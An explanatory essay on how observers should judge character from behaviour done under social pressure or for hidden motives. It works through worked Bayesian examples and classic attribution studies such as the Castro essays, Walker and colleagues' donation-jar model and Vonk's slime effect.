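In the original example, half of the guests were friendly, and 90% of the friendly guests and 30% of the unfriendly ones greeted a newcomer warmly. Now suppose that 80% of each group want to seem friendly, and that these guests always greet a newcomer warmly. The other 20% of each group behave as before.

Of 100 friendly guests, 98 greet warmly: the 80 who wish to seem friendly and 18 of the other 20. Of 100 unfriendly guests, 86 greet warmly: the 80 who wish to seem friendly and 6 of the other 20. The likelihood ratio of a warm greeting is 98 divided by 86, or 1.14, down from 3. A warm greeting now raises the probability that a guest is friendly from 50% to only 53%, compared with 75% before.

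A cool greeting still favours unfriendliness by 7 to 1, since 14 of the unfriendly guests and 2 of the friendly ones give one. The ratio hasn't changed because all the cool greetings come from guests without the wish to seem friendly, who behave as before. But only 16 of the 200 guests now greet coolly, down from 80. The mutual information between greeting and friendliness falls from about 0.30 bits to 0.04, and more than nine tenths of what remains comes from those 16 greetings.

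Even a fairly small number of people who wish to seem friendly can cause much of the drop in the ratio. If 20% of each group had this wish, the ratio would fall to 2.1, and at 50% it would fall to 1.5.

Watching the same guest for longer doesn't help much, because the wish to seem friendly probably lasts from one party to the next. If it lasts through five parties, about 92% of friendly guests and 80% of the others will greet people warmly every time. The five greetings together then give a ratio of only 1.15, whereas five independent greetings would give 1.9.

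At this party, a warm greeting is also weak evidence of the wish to seem friendly, which is itself a trait. Of the 184 warm greetings, 160 come from guests who have the wish, so a warm greeting raises the probability that a guest has it from 80% to 87%.

### Who has the wish

So far the wish has been equally common among friendly and unfriendly guests. The results change a good deal if it is more common in one group. The table still uses the original 90% and 30% for guests without the wish.

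| Who wants to seem friendly | Friendly guests who greet warmly | Unfriendly guests who greet warmly | Likelihood ratio of a warm greeting | Probability of friendliness after a warm greeting | Probability of friendliness after a cool greeting | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.30 |
| 80% of everyone | 98% | 86% | 1.14 | 53% | 12.5% | 0.04 |
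| 80% of the unfriendly, none of the friendly | 90% | 86% | 1.05 | 51% | 42% | 0.003 |
| All of the unfriendly, none of the friendly | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | 47% | 100% | 0.05 |
| 80% of the friendly, none of the unfriendly | 98% | 30% | 3.3 | 77% | 3% | 0.43 |

When 80% of the unfriendly guests wish to seem friendly and none of the friendly ones do, half as many people have the wish as when 80% of all guests do. But the greeting is much less informative, because the unfriendly guests now greet people almost as warmly as the friendly ones. Even a cool greeting is weak evidence of whether a guest is friendly.

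If every unfriendly guest wishes to seem friendly, a warm greeting counts slightly against friendliness. A cool greeting then proves that the guest is friendly, because no unfriendly guest would give one. With these figures, if no friendly guest has the wish, warmth starts to count against friendliness once more than six in seven unfriendly guests have it.

The wish to seem friendly can also make a greeting better evidence. If only friendly people have this wish, as Emrik did, they make an effort even on bad days when they might have been curt, while unfriendly people behave as before. A warm greeting then becomes slightly stronger evidence of friendliness, and a cool one becomes very strong evidence of unfriendliness, at 35 to 1.

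To judge how strongly a greeting indicates friendliness, an observer therefore needs to know how common the motive to seem friendly is among friendly people and among unfriendly people, not just how common it is overall.

The wish to seem friendly may be stronger in friendly people, who may care more about what others think of them, or in unfriendly people, who may have more to hide. Friedrichsen and Engelmann (2018), in *Who Cares About Social Image?*, tested the same question for a different trait, concern for fair trade. They first emailed people who had signed up for an experiment in Mannheim and offered them a gift of either one fair trade chocolate bar or a larger amount of ordinary chocolate. Of the 121 people in the analysis, 89 chose fair trade and 32 ordinary. The economists used this choice as a sign of who cared about fair trade when no other participant was watching.

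In the laboratory, the participants stated the most they would pay for a bar of each kind. They had a reason to answer truthfully, because a randomly drawn price decided whether they bought one. Some gave their figures privately on a computer, while others knew they would also have to stand up and announce them to the group.

In private, people who had chosen fair trade chocolate offered on average 26 cents more for the fair trade bar than for the ordinary one, while people who had chosen ordinary chocolate offered 6 cents less. In public, the first group offered 15 cents more and the second 10 cents more. The gap between the groups shrank from 32 cents to 5 and was no longer statistically significant, so someone listening to the announcements would have learned little about who cared about fair trade.

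Only the people who had chosen ordinary chocolate clearly responded to the audience. The drop from 26 to 15 cents in the other group was not significant, and it disappeared when Friedrichsen and Engelmann controlled for how much each person had earned earlier in the session. The pattern resembles the party where only unfriendly guests want to seem friendly.

This result went against the standard theory, which predicts that if everybody cares equally about their image, everybody will raise their offer by the same amount in public. The gap would then remain, and an observer who knew the size of the increase could subtract it. (A greeting that is either warm or cool leaves less room for this, because someone who already greets warmly can't move up.) The results also went against the theory that people buy ethical products to express their values, which would make an audience matter more to those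 who support fair trade.

The ordinary-chocolate group had only 32 people, split between the private and public conditions, so the lack of a significant gap in public doesn't prove that there was none. The experiment also doesn't show that unfriendly people are the ones who most want to seem friendly.

Research on narcissism comes closer to first impressions at a party. Narcissists think very highly of themselves and want others to admire them. In *Why are narcissists so charming at first sight?* (2010), 73 psychology students judged one another after brief self-introductions, and the more narcissistic students were more popular. The most attractive aspects of narcissism were entitlement and a readiness to exploit others, which also cause the most trouble later. Popularity isn't the same as warmth, but if the result held generally, a newcomer would have some reason to be wary of the most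 charming person in the room.

That finding did not hold in a larger study outside the laboratory. In *A Longitudinal Field Investigation of Narcissism and Popularity Over Time* (2020), Leckelt, Geukes and colleagues followed 126 first-year psychology students with surveys, diaries and observations of their behaviour, and found no overall correlation between narcissism and popularity. The assertive side of narcissism helped students become popular, while its antagonistic side made them less popular in the long run. On this evidence, a newcomer has no good reason to think worse of someone for introducing themselves charmingly.

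## Calculating what a behaviour shows when there was pressure to do it

Someone who isn't friendly may still act friendly because they want to seem so, have been ordered or paid to, have good manners, or fear embarrassment. In the 1960s and 1970s, social psychologists worked out rules for how observers should allow for such causes, and later researchers turned the rules into calculations.

### Choice, unshared effects and unpopular acts

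Edward Jones and Keith Davis published their theory of correspondent inference in 1965. An inference is correspondent when the observer describes the act and the trait in the same terms, as in "he dominated the meeting because he is dominant", and the trait would be enough to explain the act. The theory describes when an observer learns something new about the person from such an inference.

One condition for inferring a trait from an act is that the person chose it freely, since someone with no alternative might have done the same whatever he was like. The observer should also look for effects that only the chosen act would have. Suppose a nurse is offered two jobs that are identical except that one is on a ward for dying patients. If he takes that one, he probably wants that kind of work. If it also pays a fifth more, he may have taken it for the money.

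The last condition is that most people would not have wanted the act's result. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, give the example of a man who votes for the prohibition of alcohol. If the observer knows that everyone favours prohibition, the vote doesn't show that this man feels more strongly about alcohol than anyone else. They reduce the theory to two quantities, so that an observer learns most from an act when the person seems to have chosen it freely and few people would have done it.

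An unpopular act has fewer likely explanations, but the best one may still have little to do with character. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) gives the example of a student who might write a paper because she enjoys writing, wants to get ahead or has a deadline. If she stays up all night to finish it, only the deadline seems a strong enough reason.

Harold Kelley, another American psychologist, gave the general rule, called the discounting principle, in the early 1970s. An observer should give one possible cause of an event less credit when other plausible causes are present. Khemlani and Oppenheimer illustrate it with a man who has just bought an automatic sprinkler. He finds the lawn wet in the morning and concludes that the sprinkler worked, but becomes less sure when he reads that it rained overnight. Rain doesn't stop a sprinkler from working,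 but it makes a wet lawn more probable if the sprinkler failed. This raises the bottom half of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio falls.

### How far to discount

Kelley's principle gives the direction of the change but not its size. In the simplest case, the discount is complete. If a light bulb doesn't come on during a power cut, that is no evidence that the bulb is broken. Many psychologists treated social pressure the same way and assumed that an act under pressure was no evidence of the person's attitude or character.

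Michael Morris and Richard Larrick showed in 1995 that if another possible cause of an act is independent of the trait, an observer should discount the trait completely only when that cause would have been enough to produce the act every time. Otherwise the act is still some evidence of the trait.

*Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) uses the example of a museum with a pay-what-you-can donation jar. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the visitors are generous. When nobody is watching, 60% of generous visitors and 20% of the others donate. A donation then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the visitor is generous from 50% to 75%. Now suppose an attendant watches the jar, and half of the visitors who would not have donated do so. Then 80% of generous visitors and 60% of the others donate, so the likelihood ratio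 falls to 1.33 and a donation raises the probability from 50% to 57%. A donation would leave the probability at 50% only if the attendant was so stern that everyone donated.

Pressure is rarely that effective. Walker and colleagues point out that people escape even from jail, and that fewer than 70% of students complied when a researcher in 1980 instructed them to write in support of a controversial school policy.

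An observer may also learn about the pressure after learning about the behaviour. If the attendant watches a random half of visitors, an observer who knows only that a visitor donated should put the probability that the visitor is generous at 64%. He should lower it to 57% if he then learns that the attendant was watching, or raise it to 75% if he learns that she was at lunch.

Evidence against the other cause should undo the discount. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) describes Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be catching a cold or be allergic to a cat. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, which suggest a cat, so a cold becomes less likely. Then he hears a small dog barking next door. The dog could have left the prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold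 more likely again. Similarly, an observer who has discounted a guest's warmth because the guest wants a job should restore some of the credit after learning that the guest has already accepted another job.

### When the pressure goes with the trait

The calculations so far assume that the attendant watches generous visitors as often as other visitors. If she doesn't, her presence is evidence about the visitor. The table uses the figures above and changes only whom she watches.

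| Generous visitors she watches | Other visitors she watches | Probability of generosity after a donation | After also learning that she was watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 64% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 20% | 73% | 84% |
| 40% | 60% | 61% | 47% |

If she is on duty mainly on evenings when the museum's keenest supporters come, learning that she was there should lower the observer's estimate less, or even raise it. If she follows people who look mean, the estimate should fall below the 50% he started with. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, give a similar example of a reversal, in which two types of mosquito carry the same fever. Both rarely bite, but when they do, they almost always bite together. A feverish patient who learns that one type has bitten him should think it more likely that the other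 has too.

Once the observer knows that the attendant was watching, a donation has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in every row, and only the starting probability differs. In the third row, 80% of the people she watches are generous, so a donation raises the probability of generosity from 80% to 84%. It is easiest to consider first what sort of people come under this pressure, and then how much giving in to it changes the probability.

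Sometimes an act needs both the pressure and the trait. Suppose the jar is behind a pillar, so people donate only if the attendant mentions it, and only generous people respond. Every donor was then both prompted and generous, so the prompt is no reason to discount a donor's generosity. Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, treats discounting as the most common pattern between causes of the same event, but not the only one.

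### Degrees of pressure and degrees of generosity

So far visitors have been either generous or not, and the attendant either present or absent. Walker and colleagues allow for degrees of both. If a is the probability that a particular visitor donates, their model is

log (a ÷ (1 − a)) = s + d

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of donating. The strength of the situation, s, is positive if the situation encourages donations and negative if it discourages them. The strength of the visitor's disposition, here generosity, is d. With no pressure either way, s is 0, and a visitor with a d of 0 donates half the time. One with a d of 1 donates 73% of the time, and one with a d of −1 donates 27% of the time. An attendant whose presence makes s 1.5 raises the 73% to 92%. Adding to the log odds multiplies the odds, so an s of 3 multiplies everybody's odds of donating by about 20.

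The observer also needs to know how common each level of generosity is. In the museum example d follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of visitors are between −1 and 1. After seeing a donation, the observer weights each level of d by how common it is and by how often people at that level would donate in that situation. The average of d under these weights is the generosity he should infer:

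inferred d = ∫ d × a(s, d) × f(d) dd ÷ ∫ a(s, d) × f(d) dd

Here f(d) is the bell curve. Walker and colleagues report an inferred generosity of 0.39 for a donation without pressure. They report 0.75 when there is strong pressure against donating (s = −3). Their example is a visitor who leaves money even though the jar is missing. They report 0.08 when there is strong pressure to donate (s = 3) because the attendant says that the museum is in financial trouble and needs the visitor's help to stay open.

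Integrating the same formula numerically gives somewhat different values: 0.41, 0.86 and 0.06. A simple check supports these. When s is 3, about 93% of visitors donate and 7% refuse, and the generosity inferred for the two groups, weighted by their size, must average 0, the average for all visitors. Because the model is symmetrical, refusing when s is 3 shows as much meanness as donating when s is −3 shows generosity, so the recalculated value for refusing is −0.86. Allowing for rounding, the recalculated values of 0.06 and −0.86 average 0, but the earlier values of 0.08 and −0.75 do not. The table uses the recalculated values and adds the probability that the same visitor would donate on another day with no pressure.

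| Situation | Share who donate | Inferred generosity of donors | Inferred generosity of refusers | Donors who would give without pressure | Refusers who would give without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure (s = 0) | 50% | 0.41 | −0.41 | 59% | 41% |
| Strong pressure against donating (s = −3) | 7% | 0.86 | −0.06 | 67% | 49% |
| Strong pressure to donate (s = 3) | 93% | 0.06 | −0.86 | 51% | 33% |

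Nearly everyone donates after the attendant's plea, so an observer who sees a visitor do so should still expect him to donate about half the time when nobody asks. Someone who hears the plea and refuses is probably much less generous than average. When the jar is missing, leaving money is strong evidence of generosity, but leaving none is hardly evidence of anything.

Refusals can have other causes too. If one visitor in ten carries no cash, regardless of generosity, most of those who refuse the attendant's plea do so because they can't donate. The inferred generosity of someone who refuses then rises from −0.86 to −0.33. An observer who allows for pressure when judging donations but treats every refusal as a lack of generosity will judge people without cash too harshly.

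How much someone gives can reveal more than whether they give. Walker and colleagues imagine a visitor who has just found an envelope with $20 in $1 notes. If the attendant's plea would get an average person to put in about $16, a visitor who puts in $12 is probably less generous than average. If nobody had asked, $12 would have been a mildly good sign. Similarly, many people feel obliged to write a recommendation letter when asked, so readers count a lukewarm one against the candidate.

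The model assumes that the same pressure shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount. In the Mannheim chocolate experiment, an audience seemed to affect mainly the people who cared less about fair trade. If a plea likewise affects stingy visitors more than generous ones, a donation after it supports generosity by even less than 0.06, and could be evidence against generosity.

### Misjudging the pressure

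Suppose an observer watches from across the room and can't hear the attendant's plea. He thinks there is no pressure, so he infers a generosity of 0.41 from each donation when he should infer 0.06. He also overestimates the generosity of those who refuse, inferring −0.41 instead of −0.86. Since 93% of visitors donate, he concludes that the average visitor has a generosity of 0.36, when it is actually 0.

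The opposite mistake makes people look worse than they are. If nobody has said anything to the visitors but the observer imagines a strong plea, he gives donors almost no credit and judges refusers harshly. He will think the average visitor's generosity is −0.40.

Watching one visitor for longer makes the first mistake worse. A visitor of average generosity who hears the plea every week will donate about 95% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the plea will eventually conclude that her generosity is close to 3, a level only about one visitor in 740 reaches. He would do better to compare days with and without the attendant. If nearly everyone donates when the attendant is there and only half do when she isn't, most of the difference is probably due to her, provided that similar people visit on both kinds of day.

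Walker and colleagues regard such mistakes as misreadings of a particular situation. Someone can misread a situation and still reason correctly from that reading, but the result for the person being judged is the same as if the reasoning were faulty.

### Working through a case

Martin stays late to help a trainee finish a report, a week before his firm chooses a new team leader. To judge whether he is a helpful person, a colleague should first list the other reasons he might have stayed. He may have wanted the promotion or had an hour to fill before his train. If their manager was away, the colleague can rule out that the manager told him to stay. She should also list any reasons he had to leave, such as a ticket for a concert that evening, because staying despite them would be stronger evidence that he is helpful.

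Next she estimates how often each cause would have produced the act without the trait. Of ten unhelpful people in Martin's position, perhaps four would have stayed for the promotion and one because of the train. Cruz and colleagues describe the usual way to combine independent causes, called a "noisy-or", which is to multiply the chances that each cause fails to produce the act and subtract the result from 1. An unhelpful person would therefore stay 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46%, of the time. If helpfulness alone would keep someone there 70% of the time, a helpful person with the same other reasons would stay 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 84%, of the time. Three weak motives that would each produce an act 30% of the time will together produce it 66% of the time.

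Then she asks whether the other causes are correlated with the trait. The 84% is based on the assumption that the promotion tempts helpful and unhelpful people equally. If it tempts only unhelpful people, the figure for helpful people falls to 73%. If it tempts only helpful people, the figure for unhelpful people falls to 10%, and Martin's staying late becomes strong evidence that he is helpful.

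Finally, she updates the probability that Martin is helpful. If the promotion tempts helpful and unhelpful people equally, the likelihood ratio is 84 divided by 46, or about 1.8. If half of her colleagues are helpful, the probability then rises from 50% to 65%. It would rise to 61% if the promotion tempted only unhelpful people, and to 89% if it tempted only helpful ones. If only one colleague in five is helpful, equal temptation raises the probability from 20% to 31%.

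The four in ten is probably her least reliable figure, since she can't see how much people want the promotion. She can repeat the calculation with other values to see how much it matters. If the promotion would have kept eight people in ten at their desks, the 65% falls to 54%. If the promotion would have kept only one in ten, the figure rises to 80%. With a range that wide, she would learn more by finding out whether Martin helped trainees before the job came up.

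## How well observers allow for pressure and hidden motives

When a colleague stays late, people form an impression in moments, and hardly anyone calculates a likelihood ratio. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tested whether such impressions allow enough for the pressure the person is under. In the best-known experiments, observers allowed for only part of that pressure, and psychologists still disagree about whether this was a mistake.

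### A submarine and a space capsule

The textbook chapter *Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution* describes an early experiment that Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen published in 1961. Each participant followed a recorded interview with a man applying for a job. Some heard that he wanted to be a submariner, a job that meant living at close quarters with many people and called for someone outgoing. Others heard that he wanted to be an astronaut, which in 1961 meant days alone in a small capsule and suited someone solitary. The candidate knew what the job called for. In some interviews he presented himself as outgoing, and in others as a man who liked to work alone and seldom went out.

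The participants then estimated what percentage of his answers would be outgoing if he told the complete truth. They said 91% for the would-be astronaut who called himself outgoing, and 45% for the would-be submariner who called himself solitary. They said 71% when the candidate described himself as the job required, whether that was outgoing or solitary. They apparently gave no weight to self-descriptions that fit the job, which is reasonable if nearly every candidate tells employers what they want to hear.

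The job a candidate applies for may also be evidence about him. A man who applies to live in a submarine is probably more sociable than average, whatever he says at the interview. *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* criticises a 1972 extension of the experiment for confounding occupation with behaviour. The occupations alone could have produced its results, although both seem to affect what observers infer.

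### Essays about Castro

In their 1967 experiments, Jones and Harris expected observers to discount assigned opinions just as thoroughly. They gave 51 Duke University students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. The essay either defended or criticised Castro. The exam question printed above it showed whether the instructor had let the writer choose a side or assigned one. The readers estimated the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10, strongly against Castro, to 70, strongly in favour.

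When the writer had chosen his side, readers' average estimate of his support for Castro was 60 for a favourable essay and 17 for a critical one. When the instructor had chosen, the averages were 44 and 23. The readers allowed for the assignment, but they still thought that students told to defend Castro liked him better than students told to criticise him.

Readers in the first experiment may not have understood or believed that the writer's side was assigned. Jones and Harris therefore ran a second experiment with 97 students, in which the essay was a debater's opening speech and a team adviser had assigned the side. Readers of assigned pro-Castro speeches understood this well enough, rating the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write an assigned speech themselves, but this made no consistent difference to their estimates.

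A third experiment, with 121 students in the analysis, used recorded speeches for or against racial segregation, given by a speaker with a northern or southern accent. This time the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments, so he could give a fluent speech without having thought of the arguments himself. The table gives the gap between the average estimates for the two sides. The third experiment used a longer scale, so only the last column is comparable across all rows.

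| Experiment | Gap when the writer or speaker chose | Gap when someone else assigned the side | Share of the gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essay on Castro | 42 | 21 | 50% |
| Debate speech on Castro | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Segregation speech, northern speaker | 52 | 30 | 57% |
| Segregation speech, southern speaker | 52 | 25 | 49% |

Assigning the side cut the average gap roughly in half each time, but in the first experiment readers disagreed widely about the assigned pro-Castro essay. Their estimates had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the other conditions. Some readers took the essay almost at face value, and others almost ignored it.

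Readers also noticed when people obeyed half-heartedly. In the second experiment, some debaters gave a balanced speech despite being told to take a side. Readers put those told to criticise Castro at about 40 and those told to defend him at 33. In a 1971 experiment on legalising marijuana, which Jones ran with other colleagues, readers even concluded that a writer who argued weakly for his assigned side really favoured the other.

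### Were the readers wrong?

Jones and Harris thought readers gave the assignment too little weight, but conceded that a student could have refused it and that even one who complied chose how to argue. They expected that someone who merely read out a prepared speech under strong pressure would reveal nothing.

Gilbert and Malone (1995) argued in *The Correspondence Bias* that observers make an error when they use a person's character to explain behaviour that the situation already explains. This tendency is usually called "correspondence bias", but Gilbert and Malone argued that the term covers several different mistakes.

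An observer may not notice the pressure. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues arbitrarily made some people quizmasters and others contestants. The quizmasters wrote questions about obscure things they knew, and the contestants often couldn't answer. Observers concluded that the quizmasters were cleverer, although the contestants might have done just as well as quizmasters.

Someone who notices the pressure may still underestimate it. The psychologist Steven Sherman asked students whether they would write an essay against their own views if an experimenter requested it, and nearly three quarters predicted they would refuse. People who expect others to refuse too will overestimate how much an essay reveals about the views of someone who complied.

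Knowing about the pressure can also change what an observer sees. In 1976 Snyder and Frankel showed participants a silent film of a woman being interviewed and told them the topic was either politics or sex. Participants who learned the topic after the film allowed for it, and judged her a less anxious person when told the topic was sex. Those who learned it beforehand judged her a more anxious person when told it was sex, apparently because they expected nervousness and so saw more of it in the same film.

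Finally, an observer may infer a trait first and then fail to correct the inference. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) showed people a silent film of a nervous-looking woman, with subtitles indicating that she was discussing either sexual fantasies or hobbies. Most viewers judged her less anxious by nature if the topics were embarrassing. Viewers who had to memorise the topics while watching did not make this allowance, even though they knew what she was discussing. Someone trying to remember everyone's name at a party may be equally bad at allowing for what he knows about the other guests.

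Which correction people skip depends on what they want to find out. Krull showed in 1993 that observers who wanted to understand the situation drew conclusions about it first, and then failed to allow for the person's character if they were mentally busy. Someone who sets out to judge character is therefore especially likely to overestimate how much character explains the behaviour.

Walker and colleagues reply that psychologists have judged observers by the wrong standard, because not everyone follows instructions. For example, only about 67% of Sherman's students wrote the essay when he told them to. If the students who refused were mostly those who disagreed most strongly with the essay's position, a reader should treat writing it as some evidence that a student didn't strongly disagree.

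Each side cites only the half of Sherman's study that supports its view, but the two halves are compatible. Suppose that half of all students support a policy, and that every supporter will write in its favour when asked. If 67% of opponents will also write in its favour, an assigned essay raises the probability that its writer is a supporter from 50% to 60%. A reader who expects only 27% of opponents to comply will raise it to 79%, so he is right to raise his estimate but raises it far too much.

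But readers don't always expect so little compliance. When Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment in 1995, they also asked participants how probable various events were. On average, participants thought 85% of people would write the essay if instructed to, and their inferences about the writer were consistent with their estimates. In the example above, 85% would raise the probability to only 54%.

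### What the reanalysis shows

Walker and colleagues applied the formula from their museum example to several of the classic experiments. For the Castro essays, they assumed that opinions varied widely and that an instruction would get 88% of people with no preference to write the assigned essay. The formula then gives estimates of about 60 and 20 for chosen essays, and 52 and 28 for assigned ones. The students in the first experiment gave 60 and 17, and 44 and 23. Their estimates made partial allowance for the instruction, as the formula's did, and if anything discounted the assigned essays more. An assigned essay would have almost no effect on the formula's estimate only if more than 98% of people complied.

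The formula also accounts for an experiment that doesn't fit the idea that people always prefer to explain behaviour by character. In 1982 George Quattrone had participants read an essay about marijuana, told them the writer's real opinion, and asked how much pressure the experimenter had put on the writer. They inferred pressure to take the essay's side even when the writer already agreed with it. If neither opinion nor pressure completely determines behaviour, it makes sense to infer a little of each.

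But Walker and colleagues chose their settings rather than fitting them to the data. Nobody had asked the original readers how compelling they thought the assignment was, or how they translated an opinion into a number on the scale. For one of the marijuana experiments, they assumed a weaker instruction and a narrower spread of opinions than for the Castro essays. Most changes of this kind alter the exact numbers but not the general pattern. The reanalysis therefore shows that a careful reasoner could have answered as the students did, but not that the students reasoned carefully.

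Walker and colleagues acknowledge that two mistakes together could produce the same answers. Readers might wrongly believe that everyone would obey the instructor, and then fail to conclude that the essay is no evidence about its writer. The researchers think their own explanation is simpler and that the burden of proof is on anyone who favours the other.

The experiment with busy viewers is harder to reconcile with sound reasoning. Walker and colleagues set aside studies of this kind, arguing that such studies assume the bias and don't demonstrate it. These studies can't show that people with time to think are biased. But the busy viewers and the others saw the same film and knew the same topics, so their differing conclusions can't both be right.

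### Evidence that would separate bias from sound inference

Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, distinguishes two tests of an observer's inference: whether it follows from what the observer believes, and whether it is right about the person. Jennings suggests that observers may pass the first test while failing the second.

Jennings also sets out when an assigned essay is uninformative. Whoever assigned the sides must have ignored the writers' opinions, and the instruction must work equally well on people of every opinion. To test whether readers' inferences depended on their beliefs about these conditions, Jennings had 246 participants read essays for or against the death penalty and told them that the writers' sides were random. They still inferred opinions that matched the essays, about one point from the middle of a scale that ran four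 points each way. Participants who thought the writer had some control over the assignment inferred opinions 1.2 points from the middle, compared with 0.7 among those who understood that the writer had none. Misunderstanding accounts for some of the effect, but apparently not all of it. Participants also inferred less from the essay when they thought the writer had little choice, as they should have, but the correlation was weak.

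Accuracy is harder to test with the Castro essays because the writers were fictitious and had no real opinions. Jennings cites an experiment by Reeder, Fletcher and Furman (1989) in which readers judged essays that other participants had written on instructions. The readers' estimates of the writers' opinions were closer to the positions in the essays than to the opinions the writers reported. This is better evidence of a real mistake than the Castro experiments provide, though it doesn't show what caused the mistake.

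To find out why readers infer too much from assigned essays, researchers could record students' opinions in advance, assign each student a side at random and count how many students of each opinion refused to write. They could then ask readers to estimate both the number of refusals and each writer's opinion. If readers expected too many refusals and inferred too much from the essays, they underestimated the pressure to comply. If they estimated the refusals correctly but still inferred too much, they reasoned badly or misjudged how essays by supporters and opponents differ.

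Walker and Vul ran part of such a test in 2021 with a coin-throwing game. One group estimated how many people could throw a coin into various containers, from a shot glass to a paddling pool. Another group watched someone throw and judged his skill, and their judgements matched the formula's predictions from the first group's estimates. But Walker and Vul didn't measure how many people could actually make each throw. Coin-throwing is also an easy case, because a poor thrower can't hit a shot glass just by wanting to look skilful.

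### When observers suspect a hidden motive

An instruction is an open reason for doing something, whereas a wish like Ben's is one he would rather hide. Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller compared the two kinds of reason in 1990. Participants who learned that someone had acted on instructions still inferred that his attitude matched his behaviour, as the readers of the Castro essays had. Those with grounds to suspect that he was trying to ingratiate himself did not. Suspicion also prevented the inference in a second study, where the suspected motive was to avoid an unwanted job. A third study showed that suspicious observers were not simply unwilling to draw conclusions about anyone's character.

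The 1961 job interviews fit this pattern. The participants knew that the candidate wanted to be hired, and they ignored what he said when it was what the employer wanted to hear. So observers can discount behaviour thoroughly. That leaves unexplained why an instruction so often fails to make them do so.

In 1996, Fein argued that suspicion makes observers think more actively about what might have caused an act. If so, suspicion may prompt the effort that Gilbert and Malone thought busy observers lacked. But a hidden motive may also explain the behaviour better than pressure does. A student whose instructor tells him to defend Castro can do it half-heartedly, while one who hopes to impress a pro-Castro professor has a reason to sound convinced. Keeping suspicious observers busy would help to decide between these explanations. If suspicion works only by making people think harder, busy observers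 should go back to taking the behaviour at face value.

In three other studies, Fein and Hilton found that suspicious observers could also view someone more negatively, even when they weren't convinced that the ulterior motive had affected his behaviour. This happened especially when the observers thought his actions or motives could affect them. Martin's possible promotion was a reason to give him less credit for staying late, but not to think him less helpful than before.

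### Pleasant to the boss, rude to the staff

Observers are quick to suspect people who are nice to those with power over them. In Vonk's (1998) experiments, reported in *The slime effect*, participants found someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates extremely dislikeable and "slimy", and pleasant behaviour towards superiors made them suspect ulterior motives.

The effect was milder for a single pleasant act. In Vonk's (1999) *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, 129 participants judged 20 behaviours directed at either a superior or a subordinate. They gave likeable behaviours more moderate ratings when the recipient was a superior.

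Invented figures can illustrate how much each act should count. Suppose 95% of kind people and 90% of unkind people are pleasant to their boss on a given day, while 80% of kind people and 30% of unkind people are pleasant to a junior. Pleasantness to the boss favours kindness by only 1.06 to 1, while rudeness to the junior favours unkindness by 3.5 to 1. If the two acts are otherwise independent, an observer who sees someone be pleasant to the boss and rude to the junior should lower the probability that the person is kind from 50% to 23%, almost entirely because of the rudeness.

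The contrast also provides evidence that neither act would provide alone. A man who is rude to everyone may have poor manners or be having a bad week. But if he is charming to his boss and then rude to an assistant five minutes later, he evidently knows how to be pleasant, and his behaviour may depend on what people can do for him, a trait it seems fair to call "slimy".

People tend to welcome flattery aimed at them, even if it is insincere, while bystanders are more likely to ask what the flatterer wants. A manager who wants to know whether someone's compliments are sincere could therefore ask a colleague who has heard them but received none.

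### When suspicion dismisses sincere kindness

Observers also make the opposite mistake and attribute behaviour to the situation when it came from the person. Gilbert and Malone cite a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland in which participants gave a watchful supervisor too much credit for a worker's honesty and the worker too little. A real supervisor who assumes that people behave honestly only because he is watching will never get evidence that he can trust them by watching them more closely.

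Underestimating pressure can also lead to this kind of unfairness. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. Observers usually underestimate how many obeyed. They give too little credit to those who refused because they think anyone would have.

Suspicion matters most when people have a constant reason to wonder about others' motives. In the United States, strong social norms discourage open racial prejudice, so a Black or Latino employee praised by a White colleague may wonder whether the colleague means it or is afraid of seeming racist. According to *What Lies Beneath*, some members of minority groups believe such kindness is genuine, while others think it comes mainly from a wish not to appear prejudiced.

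Major, Kunstman and colleagues (2015) examined how people who doubt White people's motives respond to praise from them. They reasoned that such people may regard the praise as insincere and react with uncertainty and a sense of threat. Even if her doubt is reasonable, an employee who can't tell sincere praise from polite praise doesn't learn which parts of her work are good.

Suspicion can make an observer more or less accurate, depending on how it changes his judgements. Suppose he sees 100 sincere smiles and 100 false ones, and believes 80 of the sincere ones and 40 of the false ones. He makes 60 mistakes. If suspicion makes him half as likely to believe any smile, he will believe 40 sincere ones and 20 false ones, and make 80 mistakes. If it makes him look more carefully, he might still believe 80 sincere smiles but only 20 false ones, and make 40 mistakes.

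*Suspicion of White People’s Motives Relates to Relative Accuracy* reports that members of minority groups who were habitually suspicious were relatively accurate at detecting when White people's pleasant behaviour came from a wish to appear unprejudiced. Suspicion may have made them more attentive, or people who were already good at noticing such motives may have become suspicious because they noticed so many.

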